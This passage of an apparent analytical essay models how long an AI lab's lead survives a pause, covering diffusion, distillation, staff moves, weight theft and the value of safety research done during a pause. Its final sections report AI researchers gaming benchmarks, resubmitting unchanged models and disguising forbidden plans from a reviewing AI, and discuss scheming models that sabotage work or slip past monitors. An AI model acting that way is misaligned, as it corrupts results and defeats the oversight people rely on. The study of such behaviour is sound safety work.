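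The opposing view is that rivals go through the same acceleration a little later. They also have coding agents, they know which approaches worked for the leader, and they can often use the leader's released models. For example, a $20 monthly subscription gives anyone access to GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI rates "High" for self-improvement.

The two sides may be talking about different things. In Gan's model, a leader that stays six months ahead ends up with a far better AI than its rival's, but its lead is still only six months. The growing capability advantage might matter a great deal in a conflict with the rival, but it doesn't give the leader more time to spend on safety.

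The lead in months grows only if the rival takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress. If the leader needs 10 months to get from one level of capability to another, the lead grows by four months if the rival needs 14, and shrinks by three if the rival needs only seven. A shortage of computing power would slow the rival down, as would losing access to the leader's models if the leader stopped releasing them. Knowing the leader's methods would speed the rival up, because it could follow a known path.

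The record so far favours the second view, at least among American companies. GPT-4 remained the leading model for a year when AI contributed little to research. The leaders of 2025 and 2026 each stayed ahead of the nearest company for about two months, and OpenAI and Anthropic were level at the end of November 2026. But if leads widen only once AI can do most of the research, the record would not show it yet, because the models Epoch tested still had trouble designing a useful experiment.

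Differences in computing power give some reason to expect the leading developer's lead over China to widen before its lead over the nearest company does, since Chinese developers have much less revenue to spend on computing. Among the American companies, it is unclear who would benefit, since Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A leader that did widen its lead would also do so late, when AI is already doing most of the research. If it delayed pausing in the hope of a longer lead, it would have to go through the most dangerous part of development to find out whether it had one.

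## How long a lead lasts after the leader stops

If the US stopped advancing its AI, its lead over China would last longer than the present gap, because some of China's speed comes from following American work and would fade if that work stopped. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has argued that the US is only six to nine months ahead and that every month therefore counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. This treats the gap as the time the US could stop without losing its lead, which would be right if China kept advancing at its present speed whatever the US did. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that anyone planning a slowdown should ask instead what the gap would look like if the US slowed down.

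The answer is fairly encouraging for the US as a whole and much less so for a single American company.

### Why a follower slows as it catches up

Gan divides a follower's progress into research it does itself and diffusion, which is whatever it picks up from the leader, legally or otherwise. In the model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows, and hardly anything once it has nearly caught up. After the leader stops, the follower has to close the last of the gap mostly through its own research.

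The simplest version of the argument uses three quantities: G, the capability gap when the leader stops; a, the speed of the follower's own research; and δ, the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

1. At the moment of the halt, the follower advances at speed a + δG. From then on, its own research removes the same amount of the gap every month, while diffusion removes a fixed percentage of what is left.

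2. After t months, the remaining gap is (G + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ. The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which gives the catch-up time:

   T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here u = δG/a is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If u is 4, diffusion was contributing four times as much.

3. Suppose the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt. The lead in months is then the gap divided by their common speed, G/(a + δG). Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives:

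   catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio depends only on u. Without diffusion, it is 1, so the catch-up time equals the lead. It rises as diffusion becomes more important.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | u | Catch-up time ÷ lead | Catch-up time, 2-month lead | Catch-up time, 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Half | 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 months | 8.3 months |
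| 80% | 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 months | 12.1 months |

### A foreign rival and a domestic one

The next table shows a foreign follower that is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from diffusion. It measures progress in months at the leader's former pace, so the gap starts at 6 and the follower's speed at 1.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
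| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower takes twelve months to close the gap, but it closes more than two-thirds of it in the first six. For the rest of the year, the leader is ahead by less than two months of progress at its former pace. At the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, that is about two points. The uncertainty in any one model's score is much larger, so the leader would have trouble telling whether it was still ahead.

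Keeping a reserve would also shorten the leader's pause considerably. To restart while the gap was still worth one month of its former progress, the leader would have to end the pause after about eight months, not eleven, because the last part of the gap closes slowly.

If a company's nearest domestic competitor is two months behind and gets half its progress from diffusion, the competitor catches up in 2.8 months. The fading of diffusion therefore gives the company a little over three extra weeks. The 50% is illustrative, since nobody has measured this share for any pair of companies.

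Even three weeks may be an overestimate, because the formula assumes that the leader that has stopped is the only other developer the follower learns from. If OpenAI stopped alone, Google could still learn from Anthropic, and its progress from diffusion need not fade as it approached OpenAI's level. For the same reason, the twelve months for a foreign follower apply only if all the leading American companies stop. Otherwise, a Chinese developer could learn from those that kept going.

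### A rival with as much computing power

These calculations assume that the follower's own research moves at a constant speed. In Gan's full model, that research speeds up as the follower gets more computing power and better AI. Gan first considers a follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up, then followers with the same lag but stronger research of their own. Research strength here means how fast the follower's own research would go, as a percentage of the leader's full speed, if both had equally capable AI on the same date.

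| Follower's research strength | Share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months |

The last follower has as much computing power as the leader. It catches up in 4.4 months without learning anything from the leader, and would presumably catch up faster if some of the leader's knowledge spread to it.

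A follower six months behind needs less than six months to catch up because it can use as many chips as the leader has now, which is more than the leader had when it made the same progress. By the same equations, a follower two months behind would catch up in about 1.8 months.

The equations imply that such a follower would cut a six-month lead to less than three months within a year, even with both companies going at full speed.

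This matters most for Greenblatt's Plan C. The nearest American competitor is probably much more like the follower in the last row than the one in the first. A company two months ahead of it should therefore expect the competitor to catch up in roughly two months, or perhaps a little less. Applying the factor of two from the estimate for China to a domestic lead would be a mistake.

### Slowing down without stopping

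In the opening example, the leader worked at half speed while the rival kept its old pace, so the rival needed a year to close a six-month gap. A rival that depends on diffusion may never catch up.

If the leader continues at a steady speed v, the gap G grows by v each month and shrinks by a + δG, where a is the speed of the follower's own research. The gap therefore moves towards (v − a)/δ, where growth and shrinkage cancel out. The follower never overtakes if v is at least as large as a, because this level is then zero or higher. Otherwise, the follower eventually passes the leader, unless the leader finishes first.

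The foreign follower in the example does research at a fifth of the leader's former pace, so the leader could slow to that pace and stay ahead indefinitely. But slowing down would shorten the pause it could take later without losing its lead. At half speed, the gap would settle at a little over two months of progress at the leader's former pace, and the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader then stopped would fall from twelve months to just under seven.

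For the company with a two-month lead, the threshold is half speed. If it slowed to 30%, its competitor would overtake it after five months, when it would be 3.5 months behind its original schedule, compared with 2.8 months if it had stopped completely. Slowing down gives somewhat more delay in this model because the leader keeps advancing while the follower catches up. Whether slowing down is better for safety depends on what the company would do with the time, since it would also be building stronger systems for all five months.

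In the full model, the leader normally spends half its computing power on capability research. Gan finds that the leader could cut this to about 0.86% and still keep its lead over the foreign follower. The share can be this low because the follower's own research is weak and because cutting research computing to a quarter only halves the speed of progress. At 0.5%, the leader would lose its lead after about 20 months.

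The 0.86% figure looks too precise and probably too low. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. Using that ratio in Gan's threshold raises the minimum research share from 0.86% to about 14%.

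This would still be a large slowdown. Parrack concludes that the US could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own computing power and spend the rest on safety and security. But to match a domestic competitor with equal computing power, the leader would need 50%, which is its normal share, so any lasting slowdown would eventually erase its lead.

### How growing computing power shortens the time

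A leader that could stop for twelve months today may not be able to do so next year, even if the capability gap stays the same. Gan shows this with an example in which both countries pause. Neither improves its AI, but both keep installing chips, and computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs twelve months to reach the leader's level. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

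Each new chip speeds up a follower's own research, while diffusion still depends on the gap, so followers that rely on their own research gain the most. For the follower with as much computing power as the leader, the catch-up time starts at 4.4 months and falls to 2.4 months after one year and 1.2 months after two.

Export controls can slow this process in the model, but not by much. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends the original 12 months to 13.3, cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter extends them to 13.5, and halving diffusion extends them to 14.9. Diffusion is therefore the most promising target for a government trying to add months to a pause, at least if the follower depends on it as heavily as Gan assumes.

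Growing computing power can also help the leader after it restarts. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first, less than four months after restarting. The leader restarts with three years' worth of additional chips, while the follower has had nobody to learn from since taking the lead.

A leader that falls behind a weaker rival may therefore still win the race. Falling behind may still be harmful if the rival can use its temporary advantage, for example in a conflict. This result is no reassurance for a company whose competitor has as many chips as it does.

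### Where the twelve months come from

The twelve-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's model. It is the AI Futures Project's judgement, based on how much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. Gan took this figure and a six-month lead and worked backwards to the diffusion share that would reconcile them, which is 81%.

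The inferred diffusion share depends heavily on the length of the lead. If the catch-up time is still twelve months, the simple formula gives a share of 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. We can't use the model to determine which share is right or to confirm the twelve-month catch-up time.

Twelve months may be too long. In the fitted model, the foreign follower's own research is only as fast as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Chips alone would explain that difference only if the leader had nearly 60 times the follower's computing power. Published estimates of the ratio are much lower. Parrack puts the overall American advantage at about 9 to 1. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese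 ones.

Under Gan's assumption about the returns to computing power, advantages of 9 to 1 and 16 to 1 would make the follower's research strength about 33% and 25%. The table above then suggests a catch-up time of roughly 8 to 9.5 months. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 between individual companies, it would be between 6 and 7.6 months. Chinese developers may have other disadvantages, such as poorer data, that would lengthen these times, but computing power alone does not seem to justify an estimate of a full year.

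Another guess from 2026 is that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the level at which the US had stopped. It starts from a Chinese lag of about six months on current models, and of eight to ten months behind Anthropic's Mythos models, allowing for China's slower build-up of computing power. It then adds time because China could no longer distil new American models or follow newly proven methods. This range overlaps with the AI Futures Project's estimate, but both are judgements based on largely the same reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two measurements would be.

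IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and estimates that distillation lets the follower recover about six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely.

That last figure is the lag China would have without diffusion, not the time it would need to catch up from where it is now, though it does suggest an upper limit on that time. If China would reach today's American level in 13 or 14 months after relying on its own work throughout, it should get there sooner from its actual position, because borrowing has already closed about half the gap.

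Recent restrictions are a partial test of how much China depends on the US. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to as much as nine, as American companies make distillation harder and the US government restricts access to rented chips. A wider lag would fit the view that China depends heavily on the US, but it would not show how much of the dependence was on models and how much on chips, because the two restrictions came at about the same time.

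American chips that China already has would keep working if American companies stopped training new models. tilmanr and Schaeffer count smuggled computing power among the capabilities China derives from the US, alongside distillation and espionage, but in Gan's model it belongs with the follower's own research. An estimate of China's total dependence on the US would therefore overstate how much a halt would slow China down.

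### What could end a lead sooner

Gan's follower advances smoothly along the path the leader took. A breakthrough of its own would shorten the catch-up time, and the effect would be largest late in the pause. Suppose the foreign follower in the earlier example makes a discovery worth two months of the leader's former progress. If the discovery comes on the day of the halt, the follower catches up in a little under ten months. If it comes six months later, the follower passes the leader at once, because the remaining gap is less than two months of that progress.

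A follower could also concentrate its resources. The AI Futures Project's *why america wins* points out that computing power in both the US and China is divided among many companies, and that China could catch up or even take the lead if it concentrated its computing power better than the US did. An announced American halt might give the Chinese government a reason to do so. Under Gan's assumptions, a merged project with four times the computing power of the largest existing one would do its own research about twice as fast. In the simple version of the model, the twelve months would shrink to just over eight.

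Automated research is the greater worry near human-level AI. Gan allows for it by having the follower's research speed up as its AI improves, which cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 9.9 at its lowest, even if the leader races at full speed. But the follower's speedup follows the same smooth curve as the leader's. If the follower instead doubled its speed three months into the pause by automating more of its research, it would catch up in just under nine months in the simple version, rather than twelve.

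The leader might help competitors catch up by continuing to sell its systems during the pause. If those systems can do AI research, a competitor can pay to use them in its own work. The leader's model would remain just as useful for research until the competitor had one equally good, whereas the help from ordinary diffusion fades steadily as the gap closes. The leader could remove this help by restricting access, but it would lose some of the revenue it was counting on during the pause.

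*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a developer may keep its data and algorithms secret, or make discoveries that work only with its own combination of models, chips and software. A rival would then learn less from each point of the capability gap than Gan assumes. A leader that had recently become more secretive could therefore expect rivals to take longer to catch up.

But if the leader had been secretive for years and the rival had still kept pace, the rival's progress must have come mostly from its own research. The rival would then slow down only a little when the leader stopped, and the time it needed to catch up would be close to the length of the lead.

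## How copying, staff moves and theft shorten a lead

A pause blocks only some of the ways a follower learns from the leader. Once the leader stops releasing models, rivals have no new outputs from it to copy. But its employees can still leave for a competitor, and someone could steal its best model, which stays on its servers throughout the pause.

The most important channel depends on the rival. A domestic competitor learns mostly from publications, products and people who change jobs. Chinese developers find it harder to hire American companies' staff, but American officials accuse several of these developers of copying American models on a large scale. The Chinese state may also be able to break into companies that an ordinary competitor could not.

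### Published research and released products

The simplest thing a follower can learn is that something works. According to a source cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars today if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The launch did not show DeepSeek how to build a similar product, but it convinced the company's chief executive that language models were a good bet.

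A demonstration can also be enough for others to reproduce a result quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which outside researchers nearly reproduced in seven months. AlphaFold 2 needed far less computing power than today's leading models, so the example is not a good guide to how quickly a poorer developer could copy them.

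Waiting also makes research cheaper. Leading developers pay a premium for the newest training data and practice tasks, and ChinaTalk notes that suppliers often sell the same material more widely some months later at a far lower price. A follower can spend the savings on computing power.

A pause closes this channel only gradually, because the follower can keep learning from what the leader has already published and released. A pause may also give the follower new help, because the leader will want others to use its safety research, some of which also helps to build stronger systems. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government make companies publish the code and results of a minimum amount of safety work. It recognises that companies might then keep their best methods out of the experiments, making the research less relevant to their real systems, so it would let them withhold code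 that reveals a model's design. A company pausing alone would have to make the same trade-off without a regulator.

### Distillation

Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported adversarial distillation campaigns by Chinese companies and considered them a breach of contract.

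Copying gives the follower skills that the leader paid a great deal to develop. American companies now use more than half their computing power to train models by trial and error, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can train on the successful answers and skip many of the failed attempts. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. A follower's model that was already nearly as capable as the model it copies would gain less.

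The reported scale of distillation has grown quickly. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million, over about six weeks in the spring, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September it had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. OpenAI reported a smaller campaign aimed at the reasoning its models normally hide from users. ANI's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on two days in July.

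SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and argues that its findings strengthen the case for them.

The US government goes further than the companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, but some of the details they did publish are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The campaign may still have happened, but the mistake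 is a reason to be cautious about the claim that distillation explains most of China's progress.

IFP estimated that distillation cuts a thirteen-month lead by six and a half months. Saif Khan, a researcher quoted by the Hindustan Times, thinks a Chinese lag of three to six months could almost double without it.

Others think distillation matters much less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be (2026)* accepts that outputs from leading models give a new model a good start in learning to reason, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a US official said Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

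SCSP's chart, read by eye, shows Chinese models about three points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index in January 2025 and about nine points behind that November. The agencies say several Chinese companies were distilling American models during that period. The gap grew anyway, but it might have grown faster without distillation, so the test scores don't show whether distillation shortened the lead.

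The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 still scored lower, at 158 to Fable 5's 163 according to SCSP, a difference of a little over four months at the recent pace of progress. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models partly because he thought copying could narrow the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

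I therefore expect distillation to shorten the American lead over China by a few months but not to end it. It probably does much less to shorten a lead over another American company, whose own models are nearly as good as the leader's.

### The effect of withholding a model

Followers can't distil a model before its developer releases it. If all the leading American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap between the two countries' developers would probably stay about the same and might even widen. The gap between released models would look smaller, though, which could make the policy hard to defend in public.

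One company acting alone would achieve much less. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A follower could presumably switch between companies too, since the agencies' list for DeepSeek includes models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Followers would also keep the model outputs they had already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the answer to one expensive query could be used repeatedly. A Chinese team can keep that answer and train later models on it, even if the American model is no longer available. Strong open-weight models can also serve as teachers, and Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that using them removes the need for access to Claude or GPT.

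In the opening example, the leader also keeps selling its existing models during the pause, so it would need other defences for those. Anthropic says that its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99% and may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in the company's own automated tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

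Hiding the reasoning may protect less than those numbers suggest. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work, one with the exact reasoning and the other with only what a normal user sees. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the copy that saw the reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it was ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and it fell behind with less.

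A model's coding skill is especially hard to protect. When a model writes software for a customer, the customer has to see the code, and many of the tools the model calls run on the customer's own machine. A follower can copy the model's code and tool calls, and check the code by running it. So the skill that matters most for automating AI research may be one of the easier ones to copy.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access to the models they distill would set Chinese labs back only temporarily, and would hurt independent companies more than the big technology firms, which have plenty of their own data. But a temporary setback could be enough for a leader that needs only a few months.

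### Staff who change employer

An employee who joins a competitor brings knowledge that rarely appears in papers, including which promising ideas failed. Nobody has measured how much this shortens a lead. If a competitor is two months behind and about to spend three weeks on an approach the leader has already abandoned, a new hire who knows it failed could cut the gap by about a third.

Staff can move easily between the leading American companies because most are based in California, where the law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival.

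Moves from American to Chinese companies are less attractive. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. It also reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Some return, and tilmanr and Schaeffer count them among the capabilities China has derived from America.

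Staff can still leave for competitors during a pause, but they will know of no capability research newer than the halt, so later departures help a competitor less than earlier ones. The company could also limit how many people know its most valuable methods, but this would make it harder to move large numbers of staff to safety work on its best systems.

### Theft of ideas

The best-documented recent case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he took more than 1,000 files on Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. In 2023 he founded a company in China. According to one of its documents, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*,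 the company needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding.

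One employee was able to copy files from a leading developer for about a year. The case doesn't show that anyone used them to build a competitive model, and a young company could have done little with instructions for connecting thousands of chips it didn't have. The law was also slow, as Ding was sentenced more than four years after the first upload, and no court could have restored any lead Google lost.

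Stolen methods could help a lot if the rival does have chips. Suppose the methods let it get the same results with half the computing power, which is like doubling its supply. Under Gan's assumption about the returns to computing power, its research would go about 1.4 times as fast. If it was six months behind and relied on its own research, it would catch up in a little over four months. A pause would not help, because the rival would already have the methods.

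### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them, suitable software and enough chips can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Stealing them could therefore erase a capability gap in a day. In the Greenblatt and Larsen roadmap, the model at risk during the pause would be able to automate AI research.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual standard for measuring protection against the theft of model weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop.

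| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies |

A leader would probably need level 5 security to protect a near-human-level model from the Chinese state. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. That protection is roughly level 3 at best. In 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that American companies were far from secure against states.

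Nobody knows how likely a theft is in any given month. If, for illustration, the chance were 3% every month, the chance of getting through six months without a theft would be about 83% (0.97⁶). A company with a six-month lead would therefore have about a 17% chance of losing it to theft before the six months were up. The table shows how much this result depends on the assumed monthly chance.

| Assumed monthly chance of theft | Over 2 months | Over 6 months | Over 12 months |
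|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| 3% | 6% | 17% | 31% |
| 10% | 19% | 47% | 72% |

If the chance of theft is 3% a month, theft would shorten the six-month lead by less than half a month on average. That average is misleading for planning, because the company has a five-in-six chance of losing nothing but could lose the entire lead if a theft occurs.

The effect of a theft would depend on the thief's computing power. IFP estimates that a Chinese developer would have a 16-fold disadvantage. Under Gan's assumption, that developer would do research about a quarter as fast as the leader at full speed, even with a stolen copy of the leader's model. It could also run far fewer copies of the model.

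This makes it important for the leader to notice the theft. Suppose it happens one month into a five-month pause. If the leader notices and resumes work at once, it gains three-quarters of a month of progress on the thief every month, and could rebuild its six-month lead in about eight months. If it doesn't notice and completes the pause, the thief will be a month ahead when the pause ends, measured at the leader's former pace. A thief would therefore have good reason not to release anything that revealed the theft.

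The leader can also use the pause to improve its security. If it cut the monthly chance of theft from 3% to 1% after two months, the six-month risk would fall from 17% to about 10%. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the US further ahead of China at superhuman levels than racing would. A leader that kept racing with weak security would face much the same monthly risk of theft, and the model at risk would be more capable.

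## What a few months of safety work could achieve

A company that stops building stronger systems for four months can do more than four months' worth of ordinary safety research in that time, because the pause frees up researchers and computers, and AI can do part of the work. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how much AI can contribute and how much a month of research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

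### How time becomes safety research

Extra people and computers probably speed up safety research less than proportionally. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed uses half its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety research. If it stops capability research and gives that computing power to safety, safety research has eleven times as much computing power but goes only about 2.2 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety progress needs no dedicated computing power, since a developer learns some things by studying the systems it already runs. The other half doubles in speed only when its computing power quadruples. If the developer also stopped serving customers and put all its computing power into safety, safety research would go 2.7 times as fast.

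These factors are assumptions, but strongly diminishing returns seem likely over a few months. People who have spent years making systems more capable need time to learn a different field, and a team with eleven times the computers may not have eleven times as many experiments worth running.

AI could ease that shortage by proposing and running experiments itself. Progress would then be limited by steps that must happen in sequence. A training run has to finish before anyone can test the resulting model, and the test results determine what to train next. People also need time to read the results and decide whether they believe them.

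Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before. A pause of m months then produces as much as m / (1 − p + p/s) months of ordinary work. For a three-month pause, this gives:

| Speed-up from AI | Half the work can be sped up | 90% of the work can be sped up |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 30-fold | 5.8 months | 23 months |
| Unlimited | 6 months | 30 months |

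If AI can speed up only half the work, making that half ten times faster adds less than six weeks to the value of the pause. Finding ways to shorten the other half would be more useful.

Greenblatt estimates that a fifteenfold speed-up of AI research would make safety research about five times faster. This fits the formula if AI can speed up roughly 86% of safety work fifteenfold. Fitting 25 years of progress into three months, as in the argument for an early handoff, would require AI to speed up more than 99% of safety work.

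### What AI researchers can do so far

AI already does well on safety problems where success can be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards.

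Five copies worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. Each could also see what the others had tried. A separate check disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

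For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The faults became less common but did not disappear. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete setup closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours per idea to devise methods for seven of the faults. For each fault, the best AI method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the AI, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing them tested, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and was probably partly luck. A pausing company could use the same advantage, though. An AI researcher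 cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150.

Another experiment came closer to what a company would do during a pause. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours of work, the early version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour covering all ten faults. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

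These experiments were quick because a trial on a small model took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder faults will appear only when an AI works on a task for days, and that researchers will need many such runs to observe them reliably. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

AI did much worse on research that had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. The original authors then graded the agent's paper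 as if reviewing it for a leading AI conference.

The agents did all the engineering, with human help on only one software bug. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, and produced two complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents mostly failed because of poor research judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent, so a longer deadline might not have helped much.

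GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when given one of the same questions. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Better models have come out since, although the newest still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

During a pause, the company would probably make quick progress on problems it can already measure fairly easily, such as sycophancy. Progress would probably be slow on problems that are much harder to detect, such as scheming, which the company would need to rule out before a handoff.

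### Relying on an AI that may not be trustworthy

The system doing the safety research during a pause might itself be the one under suspicion.

Chen and colleagues caught their AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating.

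That is encouraging about AIs that cheat occasionally and not very well. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitoring system caught, and that system confirmed suspected cases using Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research. If a model is scheming, a copy of it may be a poor choice for checking whether it cheated. A scheming model could also behave well on sixteen hundred harmless tasks and sabotage the one that mattered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their AIs were not trying hard to avoid detection.

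A metric chosen in advance offers some protection, since a bad method usually scores badly whoever proposed it. Where there is no such metric, people have to judge the work themselves. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated research is more dangerous in these cases, because people's flawed judgement may let the AI's errors through.

An AI can also mislead people without being dishonest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their two studies, but one agent tested a handful of signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal was there. An AI that tried six tests for scheming and reported that there was none would be making the same mistake, and a company in the last month of a pause might be very willing to believe the report.

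The company could reduce the danger by giving the work to an older system that it understands better, much as Anthropic used Sonnet 5 to train the early Opus 4.8. But the older system would probably be less capable, so the company would lose some of the research speed it had delayed its pause to gain.

### How much risk a pause removes in Gan's model

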